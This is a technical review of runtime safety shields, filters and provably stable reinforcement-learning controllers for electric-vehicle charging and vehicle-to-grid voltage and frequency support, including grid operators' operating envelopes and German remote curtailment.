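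Most of the safety gain comes from the LinDistFlow correction, not the learned cap. This adaptive cap led to fewer violations than the fixed one on only two of the five networks, and on one of those the difference was negligible. Its clearer benefit is a higher reward, a measure that combines electricity cost, battery wear and service. The reward was higher than with the fixed cap on all five networks because the adaptive cap intervenes less when the risk is low, but it was still 12% to 21% lower than with no filter.

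An operator can use the same policy on a new feeder but must rebuild the filter's cable model. A policy trained on the network with 1,236 cars left violations in 0.75% and 0.57% of house-hours on the two larger networks, close to the results of policies trained on those networks. Filtering is fast enough for hourly control, adding at most 390 milliseconds per decision in the simulations.

The simulated feeder was stronger than the real one. With a car at every house, voltages on the long local cables would have collapsed, so the study reduced cable impedance to 30% of the published value. It also quadrupled transformer capacity to keep overloads from becoming the main problem.

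### Why violations remain

The cap on corrections appears to be the largest cause of the remaining violations. In a separate test on the 200-car network, the study varied the cap while keeping the same policy:

| Largest change allowed | House-hours in violation | Reward per car |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of rated power | 3.81% | −98.4 |
| 30% | 1.58% | −113.7 |
| 50% | 0.01% | −151.9 |

A cap of 50% would therefore have removed nearly all the violations there, but the reward was about 54% worse than with a cap of 20%. The study used a compromise between voltage and the cost to drivers.

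The filter also doesn't fully solve the quadratic program, because doing so for thousands of cars every hour would take too long. Instead, it goes through the predicted violations one at a time. It adjusts the plan to fix one house's voltage, trims the changes to fit the cap and moves on to the next house. After ten rounds it sends out the plan it has, even if some predicted voltages are still outside the range.

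The filter has no safety margin for prediction errors. It aims for exactly 0.95 p.u. at the lower end and starts from voltages measured an hour earlier, so an increase in household demand since then can push the voltage below the limit. Even a planner that knew the whole day in advance, but used a linear voltage model and a soft voltage limit, left violations in 1.0–1.4% of house-hours.

The service rules can then reverse a correction. A car that leaves within two hours and is still below its target isn't allowed to discharge. If a car needs at least 90% of the energy its charger could still deliver before departure, it must charge at full power. When many cars reach that point together, the filter may reduce their charging power to protect the voltage, but the rule restores it to full. The filter looks only one hour ahead, so it can't prevent this conflict by starting the cars earlier. It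 also assigns some of the correction to cars that aren't plugged in, which has no effect.

*HetGPS* also reports that its linear model overestimates how strongly charging affects voltage. In full power-flow simulations, the actual changes were typically 0.29 times the predicted ones on the 1,236-car network and 0.46 times on the largest. The model predicted the direction of the changes much more accurately, with median similarities of 0.94 and 0.97 on the two networks, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ignoring cable losses can't explain the overestimate, because it makes LinDistFlow underestimate the voltage drop. The overestimate arises partly because the model assumes every charger can deliver its rated power, while a nearly full battery takes less.

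This error can make the filter either too cautious or not cautious enough. Suppose a filter overstates the effect of charging on voltage by a factor of two. For the ten cars with an allowance of 0.05 p.u., it would permit only 40 kW of charging where 80 kW is acceptable. But if the houses have already lowered the voltage to 0.94 p.u., the cars need to discharge at about 16 kW to bring it back to 0.95 p.u. The filter would order only 8 kW, and the voltage would reach only about 0.945 p.u.

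*HetGPS* scales its predictions down to 31% of their original size when deciding whether to intervene, but calculates the correction with the original model. It does not claim that every voltage will stay within the limits, and says that certified deployment would need a margin based on validated model error.

### A shield on a transmission grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* makes the bolder claim that safety is a "runtime invariant", independent of how good the learned policy is. Its policy controls a high-voltage network in Grid2Op, a simulator widely used in competitions for grid controllers. At each step, the policy can disconnect a line or do nothing. If the shield's one-step check predicts a line loading above 98%, it replaces the action with doing nothing.

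The hardest test forced a line out of service at the start of each run, on a small network with 14 buses. The results are averages over 20 runs of at most 200 steps:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no shield | 50.4 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |

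The shield helped the ordinary policy survive about three times as long. But peak loading still averaged 114%, which contradicts the claim that the shield enforces the limit regardless of the policy. The shield's fallback is to do nothing, without verifying that this is safe. After a line fails, doing nothing may leave another line overloaded.

The hierarchical policy, which chooses from a restricted set of high-level actions, needed only one intervention every four runs, so the policy itself must account for most of its success. Twenty successful runs are also weak evidence for a guarantee, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. The study tested its controllers on a 118-bus network too, but there the ordinary policy completed all 200 steps without a shield, at almost the same peak loading as the full system. The paper suggests looking further ahead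 to catch overloads that develop over several steps.

### How correction affects learning

A policy learns from differences in reward, and a correction layer removes some of them. Suppose the policy proposes 90 kW, divided equally among the ten cars at the end of the cable, and the layer reduces this to 80 kW. Proposals of 100 kW and 110 kW would also become 80 kW and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The policy cannot learn from the reward that 90 kW is closer to an acceptable action than 110 kW.

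The consequences depend on how the training program treats the layer. The simplest option is to treat it as part of the environment, which requires no changes to the learning algorithm. If the policy proposes 110 kW and the layer reduces it to 80 kW, the policy receives the reward for 80 kW. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates an action's long-term reward, and adjust the policy to raise the critic's estimate. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for all unsafe proposals that the layer corrects to the same safe action, so it can't guide the policy back to the safe action set.

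The other option is to make the layer the last step of the policy. The program then differentiates through the quadratic program to find how a small change in the proposal affects the corrected action. When one voltage limit is active and no charger is at its maximum or minimum, this derivative is the matrix

I − c·cᵀ/(cᵀc)

where I is the identity matrix and c lists each car's effect on the limiting voltage. Multiplying the matrix by c gives zero, so changes in that direction disappear. For the ten cars, all the entries of c are equal. Reducing every proposal by 1 kW changes nothing, but moving 1 kW from one car to another passes through in full.

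Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the layer is treated as part of the environment or placed inside the policy. For some algorithms with randomised policies, the two options even produce identical training updates, but they differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3. The team compared the options on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the task of balancing indoor temperature against electricity costs in a building. With TD3, treating the layer as part of the environment gave better results on all but the pendulum, and several runs with the layer inside the policy failed to converge. An imperfect critic may help when the layer is part of the environment, because its estimates are rarely completely flat, whereas the derivative of a layer inside the policy can be exactly zero.

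The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervenes:

h = w·Σᵢ (u_i − P_i)²

A proposal of 110 kW now scores worse than one of 90 kW, so the policy learns to propose actions closer to the safe set. The designer again has to choose a weight w, and large weights seriously reduced performance on the pendulum task. But the layer corrects unsafe actions whatever the weight, so a poor choice reduces the reward without making the charging unsafe.

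When the layer is inside the policy, a reward penalty can't restore the missing derivative. Designers can instead add the squared distance to the policy's training objective, which moves proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a separate critic to predict future penalties, which can also move proposals into the interior. Both methods improved TD3 on all four tasks, and the better of the two always matched or beat the environment version with its penalty. But placing the layer inside the policy took 3–12 times as much computing time.

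The two voltage studies train their policies differently. Hou and colleagues keep the layer active during training and store the corrected actions, so the critic learns from the power that the simulated network actually exchanged. *HetGPS* penalizes voltage violations during training but adds the filter only afterwards, so its policy is never trained with corrections. On a representative day with 3,218 cars, the filter intervened in nine of the 24 hours, and in some of those hours it changed nearly every car's command. When a policy transferred from a smaller network received 25 more days of training on this one, its reward improved, but violations with the filter rose from 0.57% to 2.04%. Further training can therefore make a filtered system less safe if the filter can't fully correct the new policy's actions.

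### Can a filtered policy still be optimal?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the highest reward training can reach with a perfect safety filter equals that of the best safe policy. Every policy that acts through such a filter is safe, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. The filter also leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy can act through it and still earn its full reward.

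The proof requires a filter that blocks every action outside the safe action set and no others. The system must also start in a state from which it can stay safe, and its dynamics and rewards must follow rules that don't change over time. Under these conditions, any algorithm that would normally converge to an optimal policy can still do so with the filter. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so action aliasing can still slow learning.

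Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, using five training runs for each. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the robot could still stop safely. There were no violations with this filter, and the policies earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods.

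Voltage filters don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. In the ten-car example, where the true limit is 76 kW, a filter that permits 80 kW isn't safe, and one that stops at 74 kW is safe but blocks 2 kW of charging that the best policy could have used. A version of the same argument still applies to the stricter filter, because training can find the best policy it permits, provided an acceptable action always remains. The system can also change when neighbours install solar panels or the operator reconfigures the feeder, and the filter and policy would then need updating.

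## Can fast frequency and voltage response be guaranteed by the form of the controller?

The form of the controller can guarantee a stable response in a simplified model of the grid. If a device's response never weakens as frequency or voltage moves further from normal, it provably won't destabilise the grid, whatever else the device has learned. The proofs assume that the device responds instantly and doesn't run out of power or energy. Parked cars often don't meet these assumptions.

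### Why a shield suits fast response poorly

The voltage filters in the previous section correct charging plans that last for minutes or hours. The European draft code requires a V2G car's frequency response to begin within half a second, and the filter for 3,218 cars took most of that time for its calculation alone.

A shield must predict how an action will affect the quantity it protects, so a faster computer alone wouldn't be enough. On a continental grid with 1,500,000 MW·s of kinetic energy, a 1 MW change in a fleet's power alters the frequency by less than 0.00002 Hz per second. The next change in frequency depends almost entirely on other devices, which the fleet's shield can't observe.

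The fallback action also poses a difficulty, because doing nothing would breach the duty to respond. The fallback would therefore have to be the correct response, and a charger that can calculate that response does not need the policy's proposal.

Stability is also a property of the control rule rather than of any single action. A controller can amplify an oscillation through a series of small changes that are each harmless alone but badly timed. Researchers have therefore tried restricting the policy before training, so that it can only learn rules from a class they have proved stable.

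### The proof for frequency

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, give such a proof for devices that each measure the frequency at their own connection. The argument is easiest to follow on a grid with a single generator. Let x be the frequency's deviation from nominal, and u(x) the extra power a fleet takes from the grid in response, which is negative when the fleet discharges or cuts its charging. The swing equation becomes

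M·dx/dt = p − D·x − u(x)

where M measures inertia, p is the surplus of production over consumption, and D is the damping that generators and ordinary loads provide anyway. The frequency settles at the deviation x* where p = D·x* + u(x*).

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the settling point, positive everywhere else and always falling as the system moves. It works like the height of a ball in a bowl: if friction always lowers the ball, it must end up at the bottom. Here the function is

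V = ½M(x − x*)²

and the swing equation gives its rate of change:

dV/dt = −D(x − x*)² − (x − x*)(u(x) − u(x*))

The damping term is negative whenever x differs from x*. The other term depends on the controller. If u is monotone, meaning that it never decreases as x rises, then x − x* and u(x) − u(x*) never have opposite signs, so their product can't be negative and the controller can't increase V.

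Without the restriction, a policy might learn to save its batteries by responding less as a deviation gets worse. If its response weakened by more than D per hertz around the settling point, V would rise there and the deviation would grow.

For a network with many generators, Cui and colleagues add the energy stored in the angle differences between generators, which behave rather like stretched springs, and a small term combining angles with frequencies. They prove that if every controller is monotone, the grid returns to its settling point exponentially fast. The theorem covers starting states in which the voltage angles of directly connected points differ by less than 90 degrees, as they do in nearly all normal operation. The condition on the controller doesn't involve the grid's inertia, layout or line parameters, so an error in the training model can make the learned response less efficient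 but not unstable.

The theorem assumes that transmission lines are lossless, every voltage stays at 1 p.u. and each device responds instantly to the current frequency. It guarantees only that the frequency will settle, which may be at an unacceptable value. If an island loses 20 MW of production and all its devices together supply 20 MW per hertz, the frequency settles at 49.0 Hz, low enough for relays to disconnect customers. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies a similar monotone condition to controllers that act on an accumulated signal, a kind of control that can return the frequency to nominal.

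### Building the rule into a network

Cui and colleagues make the policy monotone through its architecture. For positive deviations, the network adds together simple functions that are zero up to a kink and straight lines beyond it:

u(x) = q₁·max(x, 0) + q₂·max(x − b₂, 0) + q₃·max(x − b₃, 0) + …

The slope after the second kink is q₁ + q₂, after the third it is q₁ + q₂ + q₃, and so on. Training adjusts these slopes directly and keeps each of them at or above zero. For example, if q₁ is 2 MW per hertz, q₂ may be −1.5 but not −3. A mirror-image function handles negative deviations, and a final step caps the output at the device's maximum power. The cap doesn't invalidate the proof, because a flat response is still monotone.

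The team tested the method on a simulated New England grid with 39 buses and ten generators, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. Over a range of starting conditions, the learned controller scored 11.39% better than a linear droop controller with optimised slopes, on a measure that combined the largest frequency deviation with the control effort. After a sudden increase in load, the two controllers had similar peak deviations, but the learned one used much less power.

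An unrestricted network trained on the same task produced large oscillations in the test, even though its training loss had levelled off. A low training loss is poor evidence of stability because training can sample only a limited number of trajectories, which here lasted two simulated seconds each.

### The proof for voltage

Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, prove a similar theorem for devices that correct voltage with reactive power. They start from the linear model in the previous section, now written for the whole feeder:

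v = X·q + e

Here v lists the voltages, q lists the reactive power each device supplies, and e is the part of the voltages that household loads and solar panels determine. The matrix X contains the cables' reactances. Each device measures only its own voltage and changes its reactive power at the rate u(v). This rate is zero inside the permitted voltage band. Outside the band, u must strictly decrease as voltage rises, so that the device increases its reactive power when voltage is low and reduces it when voltage is high.

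The Lyapunov function is V = ½uᵀXu, which changes at the rate

dV/dt = (Xu)ᵀ·G·(Xu)

where G is a diagonal matrix of the controllers' slopes. None of the slopes is positive, so V never rises, and the team shows that it stops falling only once every voltage is inside the band. The proof needs X to be positive definite, which holds whenever every cable has positive reactance. The designer has to know that supplying reactive power raises voltage, but not by how much.

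Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, extended the method to controllers that act at intervals. In each test, the controllers had to bring voltages back within 5% of nominal. The table combines the results of both studies, with recovery times averaged over 500 scenarios per network:

| Network | Linear rule (steps) | Monotone policy (steps) | Unrestricted policy (steps) | Scenarios where the unrestricted policy failed |
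|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | About 4% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 66% |
| 56 buses, single-phase | 48.4 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 30–40% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | About 63% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 57.2% |

The monotone policy restored the voltage at the controlled buses in every scenario. It was faster than the linear rule on every network and used a third less reactive power on the 56-bus network. In the scenarios where the unrestricted policy succeeded, it was usually faster than the monotone policy, taking 6.1 steps on the three-phase 123-bus network. It may have been faster partly because it succeeded mainly in easier scenarios, but Feng and colleagues see a real trade-off, because a monotone network can represent fewer responses.

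Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only buses with a controller. It also assumes that e stays constant while the controllers work, and it does not limit how long recovery takes.

For cars, the most doubtful assumption is that reactive power is unlimited. The theorem requires the response to keep growing with the voltage error, but a charger's electronics can carry only a limited current. A charger rated at 11 kVA has no capacity left for reactive power when it charges at 11 kW. At 8.8 kW it can supply √(11² − 8.8²) = 6.6 kVAr. A learned schedule that charges every car at full power therefore disables this form of voltage support, even if the voltage controller is provably stable.

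*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) includes limits on reactive power in the control problem. It also loosens the monotone condition for devices that can communicate by applying it to the controllers jointly instead of one at a time.

### Sampling and delay

A controller that acts at intervals can overshoot. Suppose a single device corrects its voltage every ΔT seconds with slope k. Each step multiplies the voltage error by 1 − ΔT·X·k. If ΔT·X·k is 0.5, the error halves at every step. At 1.5, the error changes sign at every step but still halves in size. At 2.5, it changes sign and grows by half at every step, even though the controller is monotone.

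Feng and colleagues therefore limit the slope k, which for one device must satisfy k < 2/(ΔT·X). *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) also bounds the slope of each learned controller. The designer needs at least an upper bound on X, so the guarantee is no longer independent of the grid model. The limit is easy to meet with fast electronics. On the 13-bus network, the trained controllers satisfied it if they acted more than 0.82 times per second, and the neural network computes an action in 0.37 milliseconds.

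Delay is harder to deal with. By the time a late response arrives, the frequency may have crossed its settling point, and the response then pushes it further away. Suppose a fleet supplies all of an island's reserve and follows its droop exactly, but τ seconds late. If x now measures the distance from the settling point, then

dx/dt = −a·x(t − τ), with a = f₀K/(2E)

where K is the droop response in megawatts per hertz and E the grid's kinetic energy. Oscillations die out only if a·τ is less than π/2.

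*Large-scale provision of frequency control via V2G* (Zecchino, Prostejovsky and colleagues, 2019) studies Bornholm, a Danish island whose cable to Sweden is sometimes out of service. The paper's simplified model of the island has about 390 MW·s of kinetic energy and a total droop response of 10 MW per hertz, which gives a ≈ 0.64 per second. If cars supplied the whole response, it would have to arrive within about 2.4 seconds. The commercial V2G chargers the team measured took 4 seconds to respond to local commands and 7 seconds to respond to commands from a remote aggregator.

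The team then simulated the island's full 60 kV network with 450 cars replacing a diesel generator, so that cars provided 45% of the reserve. After the loss of a 2 MW wind turbine, the outcome depended on the cars' delay:

| Delay | Frequency after the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 s | Settled faster than with the diesel generator |
| 4 s | Oscillated, then settled |
| 7 s | Oscillated for much longer before settling |
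| 10 s | Kept oscillating, with stability lost |

The simplified model was stable at any delay when cars provided less than 50% of the reserve, but the detailed simulation was unstable at 45%. Even a correct stability proof can therefore fail when the real grid has dynamics that its model omits. Zecchino and colleagues recommend keeping cars below half of the reserve and their delay below half of a calculated limit, which was 8 seconds for Bornholm.

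### A fixed droop with a learned schedule

The simplest way to cut the delay is to put the response inside the car or charger. The total power is then

P = P_s + R(f)

where P_s is the scheduled discharging power, negative for charging, and R(f) is the droop response. The learned controller sets P_s every few minutes, and the charger adds R(f) on its own. If the cloud link fails or the operator retrains the policy, the droop still works. A laboratory can test it once, without having to test every later version of the policy. This is also how the European draft code arranges matters for V2G cars, by giving the droop response priority over conflicting setpoints.

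A learned response could go into the charger in the same way. The controllers of Cui and colleagues are fixed curves made of straight segments, which an engineer can plot and inspect. But a provider of frequency containment reserve in Continental Europe must respond in proportion to the frequency deviation, so a curve that saved energy by responding weakly to small deviations would break the rules. An 11% improvement in a simulated score is also a modest reason to replace a straight line that grid operators understand.

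A policy without structural restrictions can do worse than droop. Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation*, compared the two on a simulated 34-bus feeder with V2G hubs, each able to supply 500 kW and 400 kVAr. The learned policy saw the voltage at every monitored bus and set the active and reactive power of all the hubs. Under droop, each hub reacted only to its own voltage. The table gives the hours in a day when the feeder's mean voltage was below 0.95 p.u.:

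| Test | No control | Learned policy | Droop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub, mild overload, ample batteries | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| One hub, mild overload, realistic batteries and availability | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| One hub, severe overload | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Five hubs, mild overload, ample batteries | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Five hubs, severe overload, ample batteries | 17 | 15 | 2 |

With five hubs and a severe overload, droop control pushed the inverters towards their limits and nearly eliminated the violations, while the learned policy removed only two hours of violations. Training covered loads up to four times the base level and the test peaked at three times, so unfamiliar load levels don't explain the gap. The policy also didn't have to balance voltage against cost, because its reward depended on voltage alone.

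The study used hourly steps, so it doesn't test fast response. Its mean over the whole feeder can also hide low voltages at individual houses. It compared droop with only one learning algorithm, which lacked the monotone structure that beat a linear rule in the tests by Shi and Feng. Still, operators should require a learned voltage controller to beat droop under stress before they replace droop with it.

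### Cars in a real emergency

Real fleets have already supported a grid in an emergency. The Realising Electric Vehicle-to-Grid Services project in Canberra equipped 51 Nissan LEAFs with bidirectional chargers that had to respond to frequency events within six seconds. During the trial, pv magazine's *The weekend read* (2022) reported that the same charger could take from zero to ten seconds to respond because of its firmware.

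On 13 February 2024, transmission lines failed in the state of Victoria and 90,000 customers in Melbourne lost power. Sixteen of the project's cars were plugged in at six sites in Canberra, about 500 km away. When the frequency fell below the 49.85 Hz trigger, four of the cars were charging at a combined 27.1 kW. These four stopped charging, and all 16 cars began to discharge at 5 kW each, the most the local network operator allowed. Together, the stopped charging and the discharge gave the grid 107.1 kW.

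*Fleet of EVs feeding power back into Australia's electricity grid*, a summary of the trial's findings, reports that the cars began discharging within six seconds. The chargers recorded power only every 30 seconds, and their records show all the cars at full output within a minute. The event showed that V2G cars can respond to a real emergency, but 107 kW is far too little to test whether a large fleet would keep a grid stable.

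The cars discharged for ten minutes, as the market rules required. Nine of them then began charging at their maximum of 6.3 kW before the frequency had returned to 50 Hz. Within two minutes, the fleet went from supplying 80 kW to drawing 49 kW. ANU Reporter's *Electric vehicles fed power into Australian grid during blackout* explains that the cars resumed charging by default, and that waiting another hour or two would have caused little inconvenience. A fixed rule for fast response therefore also needs to end the response safely.

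The same sites also had 23 cars without V2G, which drew 30.8 kW in total. Pausing charging for these cars and for the four V2G cars that were charging would have cut demand by 57.9 kW without discharging any battery.

### Keeping energy for the response

Stable, fast droop control still fails if the batteries are empty. In Wang and colleagues' single-hub test, realistic battery and availability limits removed most of the benefit of both controllers under a mild overload.

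A fleet that has sold 1 MW of reserve and must sustain it for 30 minutes has to deliver 0.5 MWh. If the batteries and chargers are 95% efficient when discharging, the cars must hold 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 MWh, on top of what their drivers need.

Suppose the fleet has 150 cars with 11 kW chargers, or 1.65 MW in all. Holding back 1 MW for reserve leaves up to 0.65 MW for the learned schedule. At 17:00, the cars have 1.2 MWh to spare. Electricity is expensive, so the policy discharges them at 0.4 MW for two hours:

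| Time | Spare energy (MWh) | How long an idle fleet could then supply 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 1.20 | 68 minutes |
| 18:00 | 0.78 | 44 minutes |
| 18:30 | 0.57 | 32 minutes |
| 19:00 | 0.36 | 20 minutes |

At 19:00 no charger has exceeded its rating, the fleet has kept 1 MW of discharging capacity free throughout, and the grid's frequency and voltage may be normal. But if a power station fails now, the fleet's response will stop ten minutes early. A policy that earns money from evening prices and has no penalty for low reserve energy is rewarded for following this schedule.

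Here a shield is useful, because stored energy changes slowly and the operator can measure it. Before each quarter-hour, the shield can limit the scheduled discharge to

P_s ≤ 0.95(E_s − 0.53)/0.25

where E_s is the spare energy in megawatt-hours. At 18:30, using unrounded values, this allows 0.16 MW instead of 0.4 MW. Even if the frequency fell at that moment, the fleet could complete the scheduled quarter-hour, stop its scheduled discharge and still supply the full reserve for 30 minutes. The shield needs a similar check on empty battery space, so that the fleet can also absorb power when frequency is high.

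Both checks depend on which cars stay plugged in. If 30 of the 150 cars leave at 18:30 and take a fifth of the spare energy with them, 0.45 MWh remains, and the fleet cannot deliver the reserve sold even if the policy stops discharging immediately. The operator must hold a margin for such departures or sell less reserve. *Frequency response from aggregated V2G chargers with uncertain EV connections* (O'Malley, Badesa and colleagues) identifies uncertainty about the number of connected cars as the obstacle to including V2G in existing frequency services. In Canberra, 35 of the project's 51 cars were not plugged in when the lines failed.

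## Can limits set and enforced by others stand in for a shield?

For a fleet that only charges, a power cap from the network operator can do most of a shield's work, provided that a device outside the learned policy enforces it. No mechanism now in use protects drivers' deadlines or the energy a fleet needs for reserve. Measured against the five requirements of a shield, the main mechanisms compare as follows:

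| Mechanism | Model | Measurements | Look-ahead | Authority | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Operator's estimate of the network | Often sparse on local streets | 15 minutes to a day | Only if a separate device enforces the cap | Low default cap |
| Remote curtailment (Germany) | Operator's estimate of the network | Smart meters and substations | Almost none | Yes | 4.2 kW per charger |
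| Flexible connection | Operator's study or live estimate | Site meter | Depends on the contract | Yes, with a certified limiter | Guaranteed capacity |
| Fuse | None | Its own current | None | Complete | Cuts off everyone behind it |
| Inverter trip | None | Voltage and frequency at the charger | None | Complete | Disconnects the charger |

### Operating envelopes

An operating envelope is a cap on a customer's import or export that changes with network conditions. Geth's *Dynamic operating envelopes* defines export caps as the highest values that all customers can reach at once without breaking voltage or thermal limits. A fleet can therefore obey its own caps without knowing what its neighbours are doing. The same calculation works for charging, but most experience so far is with rooftop solar in Australia.

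SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) describes a trial that began in South Australia and Victoria in September 2021. Customers in congested parts of South Australia could choose between a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW and an envelope of 1.5–10 kW per phase. Every 15 minutes, a program estimates the load and solar output at each meter and adds them up for each of more than 75,000 transformers. It compares each total with what the transformer's area can accept and divides the remaining capacity equally among the customers with envelopes.

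Suppose an area can send 60 kW back through its transformer and other houses already export 20 kW. Ten customers with envelopes would split the remaining 40 kW and get 4 kW each. If two of them can produce only 3 kW, the program gives the spare 2 kW to the other eight, who get 4.25 kW each.

The company has few measurements on local streets, so it modelled a set of typical ones. For each, it worked out how much power could flow back through the transformer before a customer's voltage rose too high. It then assigned values to the remaining transformers based on features such as line length and construction. The Victorian operator, AusNet, used voltage records from smart meters instead. It updated its estimates weekly and sent each site 24 hourly limits every night. In both states, a server sent the limits over the internet to the customer's inverter, a small gateway device or the inverter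 manufacturer's cloud service.

Sites in South Australia kept to their limits in more than 99.97% of five-minute intervals. Victorian sites exceeded theirs by more than 250 W in 1.43% of intervals, or 0.04% excluding one faulty installation. But the South Australian limits rarely restricted anyone, because they were 10 kW or the system's full capacity 99.4% of the time. If all the breaches fell in the remaining 0.6%, sites would have exceeded their limits in roughly one in twenty of those intervals. SA Power Networks attributes almost all the larger breaches to measurement intervals that didn't line up with changes in the limit.

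Chargers can also comply with a limit that is wrong. In the earlier example of ten chargers at the end of a cable, the operator could cap each at 8 kW to keep the voltage at 0.95 p.u. If the operator has recorded the cable's resistance as 0.10 ohms but it is actually 0.12, the voltage falls to 0.94 p.u. even though every charger complies. Geth reports that very few Australian deployments model low-voltage lines explicitly, and that poor network data may bias the limits.

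### Losing contact and planning ahead

During the South Australian trial, devices were in contact for only 89.3% of daylight operating hours, partly because inverters switch off in weak light. A site that loses contact needs a default limit, which is 1.5 kW in South Australia's standard offer. SA Power Networks and its partners warn that telecommunications may return later than electricity after a long outage, so the defaults determine what the inverters do until contact resumes.

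A low default limit is a good fallback for solar panels and for cars that only charge, but it can be a bad one for V2G. In the earlier example, houses behind a 42 kW transformer drew 50 kW while cars on the same side supplied 10 kW. If those cars shared one connection and lost contact, a default export limit of 1.5 kW would raise the transformer's load from 40 to 48.5 kW.

Charging controllers also need more notice of limits than solar systems do. The South Australian program calculates limits close to real time because a solar system, unlike a charging controller, can't prepare for a forecast limit. In the earlier example, ten cars need 220 kWh by 07:00 and can share 44 kW. If they start at 02:00 and the cap drops to 30 kW at 03:00, they receive only 164 kWh, an average shortfall of 5.6 kWh per car. With AusNet's day-ahead schedule, the controller could have started earlier. But a limit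 calculated the night before doesn't account for unexpected changes in demand.

### Who enforces the envelope?

In the solar trial, the inverter or gateway applied the cap, so no scheduling program could exceed it. ARENA's *Analysis of the VPP dynamic network constraint management* covers an earlier trial, in which Tesla ran a fleet of home batteries at 1,000 South Australian addresses from July 2019 to December 2020. The network operator instead sent its capacity limits to Tesla, which used them to coordinate the batteries.

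This second arrangement is the natural one for an aggregator, but it is weaker as a shield. A learned policy that receives the envelope as one more input may or may not learn to respect it, as with any constraint in training. The aggregator can fix this by also sending the envelope to a site controller, like the one at Green Energy Park, that cuts any command exceeding it.

According to a presentation published by AEMO, the Australian energy market operator, the battery fleet's compliance rules applied to five-minute averages and allowed brief excursions when the batteries responded to a frequency emergency. These rules settle a conflict that the European draft code leaves open for small V2G chargers, but they let the local voltage go outside its range for a short time.

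### Remote curtailment in Germany

Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act lets a network operator temporarily reduce the power of home chargers, heat pumps and other devices. It covers devices rated above 4.2 kW and installed since the start of 2024. The operator must leave each device at least 4.2 kW. In return for this control, it must connect the device promptly and charge a lower network fee. Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025), a municipal utility, describes the scheme as a temporary measure while the grid is expanded.

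The federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), set the detailed rules. An operator may intervene when measurements or calculations show that a local transformer or cable is at risk of overload. Operators without live measurements may instead reduce power on a fixed schedule for up to two hours a day, but only until the end of 2028. Fraunhofer CINES (2025), a German research group, notes that the regulator did not specify how operators should control the devices or which methods they may use to estimate the network's state.

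The operator can send its command to each device or to the customer's energy management system. VDE FNN's *Zielbild zur Steuerung in der Niederspannung*, from the German forum for network technology, explains that direct control reduces the charger to its minimum even if rooftop solar panels could supply more. With an energy management system, the cap applies to what the customer draws from the grid, so a car can charge at 4.2 kW from the grid and add power from the panels.

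Section 14a provides the authority and the fallback that a shield needs, but it covers only consumption, so it can't stop discharging cars from raising the voltage. It also doesn't help a driver when the learned policy has delayed charging too long. A car that needs 22 kWh and has two hours left must charge at 11 kW throughout, so an hour at 4.2 kW would leave it 6.8 kWh short.

There appears to be no public national count of how often operators have used these powers. Bundesnetzagentur and Bundeskartellamt's *Monitoringbericht 2025* (2025) counts 264,874 connections under the new rules at the end of 2024, about 64,600 of them with chargers, but its chapter on these devices does not report how often operators intervened. *Zuverlässigkeitsanalyse der Prozesskette für eine netzorientierte Steuerung nach §14a EnWG* (Weitzel, Echternacht and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schleswig-Holstein Netz,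 a large operator, had only recently begun controlling individual devices in a pilot.

### How reliable is the chain?

Weitzel and colleagues studied whether that operator could detect an overload and get a command through to the chargers. They analysed a year of minute-by-minute data from about 300 smart meters. On average, meters connected by mobile network delivered 87.5% of their readings, and meters that communicated over the power line delivered 78.3%. No meter delivered anything 3.7% of the time, and some of these gaps lasted hours. Because the meters were on different local networks, the team attributed these gaps to the central systems that collect the data.

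For a local network with 80 connections, the operator needs readings from 12 meters as well as from the substation. The team multiplied the availability of two central applications, the data-collection systems and the 12 meters:

0.995 × 0.995 × 0.963 × 0.908¹² = 0.299

The operator therefore has all 12 readings only 29.9% of the time. It expects about 40 hours of congestion a year on this network. If missing data and congestion are unrelated, it would lack a full set of readings in 28 of those hours, so the system would fail 70% of the time it is needed. That failure rate is more useful for judging a protective system than the share of the whole year, 0.32%, that leads Weitzel and colleagues to describe the risk as small.

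This test is strict because 11 readings may be nearly as good as 12. A spare thirteenth meter raises the chance of having at least 12 readings to 63%. In an example network, the chance of reaching all six chargers to control them is 38.9%, a figure based partly on expert estimates. The operator can compensate by reducing power at more chargers than it needs to.

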